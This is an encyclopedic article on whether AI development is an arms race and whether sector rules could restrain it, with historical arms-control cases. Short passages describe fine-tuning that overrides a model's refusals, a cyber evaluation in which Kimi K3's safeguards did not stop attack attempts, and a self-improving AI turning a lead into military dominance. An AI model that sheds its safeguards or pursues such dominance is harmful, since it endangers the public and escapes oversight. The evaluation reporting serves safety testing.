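# Arms races in AI development and whether sector-specific regulation can mitigate them

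## The question, the competitors and the kinds of rule

"AI arms race" is a common name for the competition among companies and states to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The name comes from military history, where rival states in an arms race build up weapons in response to each other. Scholars disagree about whether it fits AI. The worry is that competitors, because they fear falling behind, may test their systems less, release them sooner and put them into weapons faster than they would without rivals.

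Proposals for restraining the competition differ mostly in scale. Some people want a worldwide treaty or agency with authority over all AI development. Others prefer sector-specific regulation, meaning separate rules for AI in medicine, aviation, finance and the military, usually issued by the regulators who already know those fields. Whether these rules could weaken a race depends on which stage of AI development the competitors are racing in and on where the rules apply.

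### From chips to products

The most capable AI systems are general models. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a medical question. This makes AI a general-purpose technology like electricity, with uses across most of the economy.

Making such a model starts with specialised chips, which developers and cloud companies install in large numbers in data centres. The developer trains the model on these chips, using software that adjusts billions or even trillions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Further training shapes its behaviour, including which requests it refuses. The developer can then keep the weights on its own servers and sell access (a closed model) or publish them for anyone to download (an open-weight model). Nobody can recall weights once they are public, whereas the developer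 can still alter or withdraw a closed model.

Other companies then turn the general model into products. In an example from *AI Supply Chains* (2025), one organisation trains a language model and the maker of a healthcare app fine-tunes it (trains it a little further on new data). *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. The developer of the general model also sells the computing power for fine-tuning to the companies that adapt it.

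The developer of the general model is at the upstream end of this chain. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another actor's model, whether by fine-tuning or by scaffolding (surrounding the model with other software, such as tools it can operate). "Downstream" is also used more loosely to include the hospital or bank that runs the finished product unchanged. A rule can apply at any point in the chain.

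| Stage | Who acts there | What a rule there can require |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chip makers, cloud companies | A licence before selling or renting out large amounts of computing power |
| Training | Upstream developer | Tests for dangerous abilities; protection of the weights against theft |
| Release | Upstream developer | Safeguards against misuse; limits on how customers may modify the model |
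| Adaptation | Downstream developer | Fresh tests after a modification; reports of incidents |
| Use | Hospitals, banks, airlines, armed forces | Evidence that the product is safe for that purpose |

Regulating only one stage of the chain cannot address every risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that nobody in the chain has all the relevant information: users know best what they will do with a system and how a failure would harm them, but they may not know about weaknesses that the developer found months earlier. Some problems take less work to fix upstream. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that it makes more sense to stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data at the source than to ask every downstream firm to build its own filter. Other problems appear only after someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular workplace, and the developer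 could not have foreseen them.

Downstream firms can also undo upstream safeguards. For example, later fine-tuning may override a model's training to refuse questions about acquiring chemical weapons. Williams and colleagues therefore expect that upstream developers will need legal duties to guard against dangerous modifications. They would regulate downstream developers directly only if those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They assume that governments will regulate upstream developers anyway and explain how to complete that regime, but they do not settle how much sector rules could do without it.

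### Who is competing

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The order among the leading American companies changes within weeks. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models on a composite index of tests, scored Anthropic's best model at 58 points, OpenAI's at 57 and Google's at 50. Three weeks later, a newer Google model scored 60 but ranked only third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, also train models near the frontier. Companies in this position are called frontier developers.

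The main Chinese competitors are Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). Kimi K3 ranked third in the world shortly after its release in July and had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

How far behind they are depends on the test. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested only hacking skills. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), it found DeepSeek's model and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models on narrow tasks, down from a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025.

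Harder tasks give a less flattering picture. The two institutes together set Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the strongest US models reached 28.5. In 41 attempts to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. These results, from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), rest on a small set of tests. In October the best open-weight contender also fell from 3 points behind the leader to 12 on Artificial Analysis' index, but the firm had just rebuilt that index with most of its weight on private tests, and much of the change probably comes from the new yardstick. (It may be the better yardstick, since a developer cannot tune a model to questions it has never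 seen.)

The Chinese companies stay this close with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in a single year as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Efficient engineering and distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one) make up some of the difference. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to offset their shortage of chips (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

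The US and Chinese governments are competing too, and both want to win but are alarmed by what winning involves. The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 adds licensing requirements to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from US chips in other countries' data centres, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chinese leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance, but also for a global framework to govern AI. In September, before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, China's state security minister warned that hostile forces could turn AI against the country's political system. The minister gave Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of how AI makes software flaws easier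 to find and "weaponize", ABC News reported.

### Four kinds of rule

Four terms recur in arguments about how to govern all this.

- *Sector-specific regulation* means rules for AI within one field of use, which that field's existing regulator usually writes and enforces. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, reviews AI software that reads medical scans before the maker may sell it.
- *Horizontal regulation* means one set of AI rules for all fields of use. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example.
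- *A single global regime* would be one worldwide treaty or agency with authority over AI development as a whole. None exists. A treaty that capped the computing power in any training run, and sent inspectors into data centres to check, would be one.
- *A regime complex* is a set of overlapping international bodies and agreements with no single authority above them. AI governance already fits that description, according to *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

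The political scientists Raustiala and Victor introduced the idea of a regime complex in 2004. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis of the AI regime complex, which covered more than a hundred institutions and found them concentrated in Europe, with little division of labour between them. Newer organisations, such as WAICO, keep joining. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) concluded that fragmentation has real drawbacks but also lets competing forums experiment and adapt.

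The four terms belong on two separate scales. "Sector-specific" and "horizontal" describe how many fields of use a rule covers, while "single global regime" and "regime complex" describe how international authority is arranged. A sector rule can therefore be worldwide, as in civil aviation, where a United Nations agency sets safety standards for almost every country, and a horizontal law can apply in only one country. When someone compares sector rules with a global regime, the two options differ in both respects, so an advantage of one over the other might come from either difference.

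### What it would mean to mitigate a race

"Mitigate" can mean slowing development down, making developers less willing to skimp on safety, or reducing the harm finished systems cause. A rule may achieve one of these without helping with the others.

The American computing rule of 19 November could considerably slow two competitors, Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai's next flagship model was already late, partly because US companies have become better at blocking distillation, and people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the rule could delay its release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Business Times, citing similar sources, reported that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. The rule does not require either company to test its models more carefully or limit how fast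 American companies develop theirs.

Slowing one competitor is also different from slowing the whole race, because one competitor's progress can depend on another's. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part that derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which cannot be inferred from today's lag in months. The home-grown part would presumably keep advancing during an American slowdown, while the rest would have less to draw on. Whether a slowdown would give China the lead therefore depends a good deal on the relative size of the two parts.

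Rules against skimping on safety typically set a safety floor, a minimum level of safety that every competitor must meet, so that no company falls behind by being careful. A floor might catch a problem like the one found in Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits and carry out attacks when UK AISI and CAISI asked it to. (The institutes had switched off the safeguards of the closed US models to measure their full abilities, so the results cannot be used to compare the models' protections.) Requiring a developer to fix such a problem before release might delay the release by a few weeks, but it would not by itself make anyone less eager to build the next model.

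A rule can reduce harm without slowing the race. If a health regulator requires proof that a diagnostic tool works on the patients it will be used on, those patients are safer even if the company that trained the underlying model never learns of the requirement. The rule could even intensify the competition slightly, since hospitals buy more of the tools they trust and some of that money goes to the model's developer. Reducing harm and slowing the race can conflict in other ways too. For example, a developer delayed by a rule might cut its testing short to make up the time.

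Can rules on the uses of AI restrain a race in general capability? Most sector rules apply near the bottom of the chain, at adaptation and use, where the case that they reduce harm is most straightforward, but the race is at the top. A frontier developer trains one model for every field, so no health or aviation authority has charge of the training run, and the developer can finish a stronger model before any hospital or airline has bought it. Sector rules could still influence developers through money and legal liability. If regulated industries are a large enough part of the market, and will buy only models that meet their regulators' standards, developers have reason to build to those standards from the start. That pressure will be weak if what developers and governments are competing for lies mostly outside those industries.

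## Whether AI development is an arms race

The term "arms race" has been applied both to AI weapons and to competition for technological leadership in AI. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. In a 2019 debate, Andrew Yang, then seeking the Democratic nomination for US president, said the country was potentially "losing the AI arms race to China right now". He cited China's access to data and its investment in AI research, according to Foreign Policy (2019).

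### What counts as an arms race

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, tests the phrase against a definition that Michael Wallace published in 1979. Wallace required four things:

- Military spending grows abnormally fast in two or more countries at the same time. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 to 25 percent.
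- The growth comes from the military rivalry itself and not from domestic causes.
- The countries' foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
- Their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Scholars commonly identify an arms race by military spending or forces that grow faster than normal, though they set different thresholds and some set none. A country that modernises its forces is not automatically in an arms race, even if it has a particular rival in mind. The usual examples of arms races are the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the Cold War.

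### Fear and aggression as causes

Countries can end up in an arms race without any of them wanting to attack. Suppose one country builds missile defences to survive an attack. Its neighbour notices that the country could now also start a war with less fear of retaliation, and buys more missiles. Robert Jervis described this situation in 1978 as the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure.

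Scharre also cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's caution that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter the rival from attacking. The harm comes from the rival's response, which can leave both sides poorer and no safer.

The spiral model extends the security dilemma over time. Each government knows that its own weapons are defensive, assumes that the other government knows this too, and so reads the other's build-up as hostile. Mistrust grows with every round and makes war more likely. In the rival view, often called the deterrence model, build-ups begin with a state that has aggressive aims. Its opponents must then arm to make an attack too damaging for the attacker, because restraint would encourage aggression. The models therefore imply opposite policies, with reassurance and limits on weapons if fear drives the build-up and faster arming if aggression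 does.

Statistical studies have not settled the dispute, partly because scholars disagree about how to measure an arms race. The 1930s are the standard case against the spiral model. According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, British prime minister Neville Chamberlain hoped to halt the arms race by addressing Germany's political grievances, but the Munich agreement of 1938 accelerated it. The period also fits the deterrence model poorly, because by 1939 Hitler accepted that Germany's rivals were out-producing it and chose to risk war anyway.

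In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser asks whether arming is a state's best way to protect itself, rather than whether arms races cause wars. Sometimes it is, for example when attack is easier than defence, or when a new technology makes a leading power's existing weapons obsolete. Someone who expects AI to make American weapons obsolete therefore has a reasonable argument for the United States to race, whatever China intends.

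### Other competitions with the same name

People also use "arms race" for competitions in which nobody builds weapons.

| Competition | What the competitors want | How it ends | What the runner-up gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Military advantage over a rival | By agreement, exhaustion or war | Less security than before |
| Technology race | To reach a capability first | At a milestone, if there is one | Often the same capability, later |
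| Patent race | The exclusive legal right to an invention | When one competitor secures the patent | Little or nothing, however close the finish |
| Market competition | Customers and revenue | It need not end | A smaller share, which may still be profitable |

Whether AI competition has a single winner matters for safety because a competitor who gets nothing for second place has more reason to take risks. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", compares AI competition to the space race, which had an obvious milestone. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon and that competitors will keep gaining and losing the lead.

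### Armies, companies and countries

Scharre found that even military AI, the best candidate for an arms race because it involves weapons, fell well short of Wallace's definition. Bloomberg Government estimated that the 2020 US defence budget included $5 billion for AI research and development, about 0.7 percent of the total. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition", in which the military whose culture best absorbs the technology gains the advantage.

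Spending may be a poor measure, though. At 1 percent of the defence budget, AI spending could double in a year and add only one percentage point to the budget's growth, far below Wallace's threshold. Companies also make most of the investment in AI, and although little of it is for weapons, armed forces can use some of the results. Two militaries could therefore compete hard in AI without much of that competition appearing in either defence budget. Arbel and Tokson quote US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI "is going to be a race" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not quite match those of its users.

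Scharre expects the worst military competition to be in speed. If one side automates its decisions to react faster, the other must automate to keep up, until people can no longer control the fighting. Automated trading similarly contributed to "flash crashes" in finance. Regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too quickly. No regulator has authority over states, so they would have to agree on any similar safeguard themselves.

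Militaries can also skimp on safety without pressure from a rival. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, according to Scharre. Minimum testing requirements would therefore be useful even if the rivalry with China ended.

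Competition between AI companies does not meet Wallace's definition of an arms race, because companies are not states and their revenue is not military spending. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* also argues that the leading companies seek profit and market share and are not building weapons. The market also does not clearly reward only the winner. Arbel and Tokson note that AI products show few network effects (the advantage a product gains when more people use it), that customers can switch models easily, and that the ranking of the leading laboratories changes monthly. They acknowledge that companies may still find more durable advantages.

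Companies can still race to the bottom on safety, but unlike states, they are subject to a government. A government can impose the same minimum safety standard on every company in its territory, much as financial regulators imposed circuit breakers on traders who would not have adopted them on their own. Competition between American companies is therefore easier to restrain than competition between the United States and China, if the government is willing.

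The competition between the two countries in general capability partly fits the definition. Scharre accepts that they are arguably comparable in strength and closely tied in their defence policies. However, they are competing over a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI has so many uses besides weapons. They also agree that this competition could include an arms race in military applications.

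"Technology race" is a better name for AI development than "arms race", but a country can still lose a great deal of security in a technology race. Scharre gives the industrial revolution as an example. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7 percent in Russia. China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900, while Europe's rose from about a quarter to 62 percent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than four fifths of the world's land. This history supports the fear of falling behind, but it gives less support to the idea that a few months matter, because the gap opened over a century as whole economies adopted the new machines.

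### If the lead were decisive

The strategic case for treating AI as an arms race depends on what future systems might do. Once AI can do most AI research, each improvement would speed up the next (recursive self-improvement). The first developer to reach that point might pull away from its rivals and turn the lead into military dominance, for example by finding ways around their defences. A government that believed this would see a rival's data centre as a threat, much like a missile base, so the security dilemma would apply to general AI even though nobody had built a weapon.

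Some strategists already reason this way. Hatz describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues modelled on nuclear deterrence. Under it, a state that tried to dominate the world through superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would have to expect attacks on its AI infrastructure.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead in AI would last. They argue that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would slow even an AI that could improve itself. Unless self-improvement brought exponential growth, competitors would soon catch up once their own systems could improve themselves too.

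Exponential growth would not by itself make a lead decisive. Suppose that two developers follow the same path and one is $L$ months behind. If capability doubles every $D$ months, the leader's capability is always $2^{L/D}$ times the follower's. With Epoch AI's estimate of an average Chinese lag of seven months, that ratio is about 1.5 if capability doubles every year and 128 if it doubles every month. The lag in months is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous second place would be, since the same lag could matter very little or enormously depending on the speed of progress. This calculation is simplified, because real capability is not a single number and the follower might copy from the leader or run short of chips.

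Arbel and Tokson argue that even a large advantage would bring lasting victory only if the leader disabled its competitor, by conquering it, destroying its research capacity or credibly threatening to annihilate it. They also warn that a country might strike first if it saw a rival about to acquire a superweapon. In doing so, they concede part of the case they are arguing against, since fear of falling fatally behind is what makes real arms races dangerous. General AI competition looks like a technology race that could acquire the worst features of an arms race if governments came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the leader would win for good.

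### Race language as an argument against regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines how people use the "arms race" label rather than whether it is accurate. Abiri coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than oversight could. A country that accepts this belief tries to win first and deal with safety later.

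Abiri's American examples come from both government and industry. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January 2025 and described its requirements as a threat to American technological leadership. That May, Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" and said the way to beat China was not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The same month, after supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the arms race, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it never became law.

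Companies made similar arguments when the White House asked for advice on its Action Plan. OpenAI wrote that state laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic urged the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment. The argument predates the current rivalry over language models. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

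These examples show that people often cite the AI race to oppose rules, but not how often the argument succeeds. The failure of the ban on state laws suggests that it sometimes doesn't. Abiri's stronger contribution is to identify three assumptions that must all be true for the argument to hold.

Abiri disputes the first assumption, that speed gives a lasting lead, because AI spreads too quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Throughout, American developers had about ten times as much computing infrastructure as Chinese developers. Arbel and Tokson also cite o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the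 release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

Those figures make the gap look smaller than it is. Good models were approaching the maximum score on MMLU, which reduces the measured difference between them, and the cyberattack tests of Kimi K3 in 2026 showed a much wider gap. Some technological leads also last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print advanced chips, both of which depend on manufacturing skill that outsiders struggle to copy. They think AI knowledge leaks more easily. The United States has nonetheless kept its lead in AI, though that lead has been short.

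For AI development to be an arms race, regulation must also slow developers enough to matter. Abiri argues that good rules impose little burden and can even save time. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority cut the average time to authorise a new product by 40 percent for firms in its "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme. The median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that set deadlines and gave the agency more resources. However, both examples compare a faster review with a slower one, while a developer who opposes regulation wants no review at all.

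One of Abiri's own examples suggests the opposite. China required a security assessment before Baidu could release its chatbot ERNIE Bot, which delayed the product by about six months. The example does show that China regulates too, as Abiri intends, but six months is nearly the whole of the average American lead. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks, so the delay probably came more from the procedure being new than from the safety review itself.

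The last assumption is that being first makes a country safer even if it gets there carelessly. Abiri argues that the country would be less safe, because without tests of models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, attackers would gain access to the same dangerous abilities, and the country might deploy systems it could not control.

Many people who fear falling behind have reasons beyond avoiding regulation. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI it "will fall behind everywhere". Vice President JD Vance worries that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Such warnings draw on the deterrence model, in which a strong country can prevent a war that a weaker one would have to fight. Even a brief lead could be valuable in some fields. For example, a country whose AI finds software flaws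 a few months before its rival's does can repair its own systems first.

Someone can fear losing an AI race without supporting deregulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. In September 2026 he announced a precautionary slowdown, while still warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He also wants to slow China by keeping American restrictions on chip sales.

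Abiri's reasoning refutes the general claim that adopting safety rules means losing the race, but it cannot show that every rule would cause little delay. Given a lead of about seven months, evaluating a rule on frontier developers requires weighing the months of delay it would cause against the protection it would provide. The objection applies much less to rules on how hospitals or banks use AI, because they do not delay the training of the next general model.

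### Who says they are racing whom

Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged them to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen has called AI a commanding height in the competition among major powers. In these statements, which Abiri collects, the speakers usually tie catching up to self-reliance.

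The Chinese and American governments each blame the other for starting their rivalry in AI. At the UN Security Council in 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others' development. Beijing has since accused Washington of trying to build a monopoly in AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Washington accuses China of maliciously extracting capabilities from American models.

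The United States and China are also partly in different races, so a country could win one and lose the other. ABC News reports that American companies are pursuing the most capable models, while China wants the widest possible adoption of its cheaper, open ones.

China has loosened some rules to promote AI development, though less than talk of an arms race might suggest. Its 2023 measures on generative AI dropped a draft requirement to license every service in advance, but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri sees this as a narrower form of the Regulation Sacrifice, and cautions that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so outsiders must infer its motives from speeches and successive drafts.

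The reaction to Amodei's proposed slowdown shows how easily a security dilemma can arise. Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would "require cooperation with China", but also called for continued chip restrictions on the country. Beijing saw the proposed safety measure as containment. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Arbel and Tokson argue that race language itself creates a security dilemma, because each side's talk of winning gives the other a reason to speed up.

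Some Chinese figures are more conciliatory. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said in September that there was "a growing need" for cooperation. At their summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House used Trump's preferred name, "super intelligence", where China's State Council used "AI". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

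If the spiral model describes this rivalry, talks could help even without limits on anyone's AI, because each government could learn what the other fears. They would help much less if either government wants dominance for its own sake. Trump has repeatedly said that whoever wins with AI "wins", which makes it harder for Beijing to believe that the United States is driven by fear rather than a desire for dominance.

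## How nuclear, naval and biological arms races were limited

Rival governments limited arms races several times in the twentieth century, often while trusting each other as little as Washington and Beijing do now. They usually restricted only one kind of weapon. This is relevant to sector-specific AI rules because a limit on one category can cause displacement, in which competitors move money and effort into whatever the limit does not cover.

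### Battleships and cruisers

From about 1898 Germany tried to build a battle fleet large enough to threaten Britain's. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made every older one obsolete, including Britain's own. This narrowed Britain's lead, and both countries spent heavily on dreadnoughts. Talks in 1912 failed because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. The race ended without a treaty, when Germany fell behind and moved money to its army.

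After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began another battleship race. Admiral David Beatty, head of the Royal Navy, vowed never to surrender "supremacy of the sea to America", according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, but British enthusiasm soon faded. Americans wanted lower spending and feared that a naval race would lead to another world war, according to the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty*. Japan's leaders feared that they would be diplomatically isolated if they refused to negotiate and would face revolt at home if they kept spending, according to a 1922 account, Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*.

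The United States, Britain and Japan signed a treaty with France and Italy in Washington in February 1922. The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of aircraft carriers and of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Cruisers, destroyers, submarines |
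|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | No total |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | No total |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | No total |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | No total |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | No total |

The capital ships of the United States, Britain and Japan were therefore in the ratio 5:5:3. These ceilings were lower than existing fleets, so most signatories scrapped many battleships, according to the U.S. Navy. A country had six months to make a surplus ship unfit for combat and 18 months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. The three countries kept 50 capital ships between them and built almost no new ones for more than a decade.

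To close some loopholes, the negotiators barred the signatories from arming merchant ships in peacetime, building oversized warships for other countries, and giving or selling warships to foreign navies. They also froze naval bases across much of the western Pacific. This made a smaller fleet more acceptable to Japan, because American and British ships would have to fight far from a well-equipped port.

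The treaty had no inspectors. Governments exchanged information about new ships and relied on naval attachés and spies for the rest. This worked fairly well for battleships, which take years to build in shipyards that foreigners can watch, but a ship's exact weight is harder to judge from outside. In 1936 an accident forced the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* to dock at Gibraltar, where the British discovered that it was well over the weight limit.

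Competition soon moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. Most existing cruisers were considerably smaller. After 1922 no navy was willing to build a cruiser smaller than the permitted maximum, and a race to build cruisers of that size followed, according to the online encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*.

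The treaty also allowed navies to finish some hulls due to be scrapped as aircraft carriers. The United States and Japan each converted two, and both Japanese ships later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The treaty had helped shift effort from battleships, which were becoming obsolete, to the carriers that would replace them.

In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan tried to close the gap with a treaty signed in London. It limited destroyers, submarines and cruisers, and divided cruisers into "heavy" and "light" by the size of their guns, as EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* describes. Japan and the United States responded by building large "light" cruisers with fifteen smaller guns each, and Japan later rearmed its ships with 8-inch guns.

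The naval limits collapsed mainly for political reasons. Many Japanese officers had resented the lower ratio from the start, and the politicians who supported the treaties lost influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. Japan demanded equality, was refused, and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave. The treaty ended two years later under its exit clause, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines as a precedent.

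Historians disagree about whether the naval treaties did any good. Defenders credit them with more than a decade without a battleship race. Critics argue that the treaties restrained the democracies while Japan prepared for war, and that the ratio gave Japanese nationalists a grievance. However, for years the US Congress declined to fund as many ships as the treaties allowed, so the limits cannot have been the main constraint on the American navy.

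### The Baruch Plan

Efforts to control nuclear weapons began before anyone had built one. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. Katja Grace concluded in a 2015 study, which Hatz summarises, that his success was limited or ambiguous.

In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch made a far more ambitious proposal, asking the United Nations to create an international authority that would control uranium and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. It abstained when a UN commission voted on the plan that December, and the abstention in practice ended the plan. The Soviet Union tested its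 own bomb in 1949.

Governments would normally have dismissed such a proposal as naive. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* argues that it was taken seriously because the technology was spectacularly disruptive and there was a sense of crisis in international politics. People had also seen what the bomb did to two cities. Governments may have to make decisions about a future technology before it has caused a visible disaster.

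Zaidi and Dafoe, in a work Hatz reviews, blame the plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If tension and secrecy were the main obstacles, earlier and more open diplomacy might have helped. But if the main obstacle was that the Soviet Union had to stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs, goodwill would not have been enough. Stalin might also have rejected any plan that left him without a bomb.

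### Nuclear tests

Governments had more success with narrower limits. By the late 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests was turning up in milk and in children's teeth, and protests were spreading. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all tests but could not agree on how to check compliance, because instruments could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. The United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered at most three.

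In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where other countries could detect an explosion from a distance. They left out underground tests, which they could not check. Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later* that the nuclear powers kept developing new weapons by testing them underground. About three quarters of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests were underground. France and China did not sign the treaty, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

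The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout from nuclear tests but barely slowed the arms race. Reducing harm is also the easiest way for sector-specific regulation to mitigate an AI race.

The United States and the Soviet Union later also limited the size of underground tests. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a 1974 treaty capped them at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but stalled in the US Senate during arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1996 the UN adopted a ban on all nuclear tests, but it has never come into force. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

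Nuclear testing stopped anyway. The United States last tested in 1992 and China in 1996, and only North Korea has tested in this century, most recently in 2017. The established powers give up relatively little by not testing, because they have data from earlier tests and can use computer simulations to maintain their warheads. They could still resume testing, as both the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to do, according to Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

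### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits who may have nuclear weapons. The five countries that had tested them before 1967 may keep them but must pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire them and get access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*.

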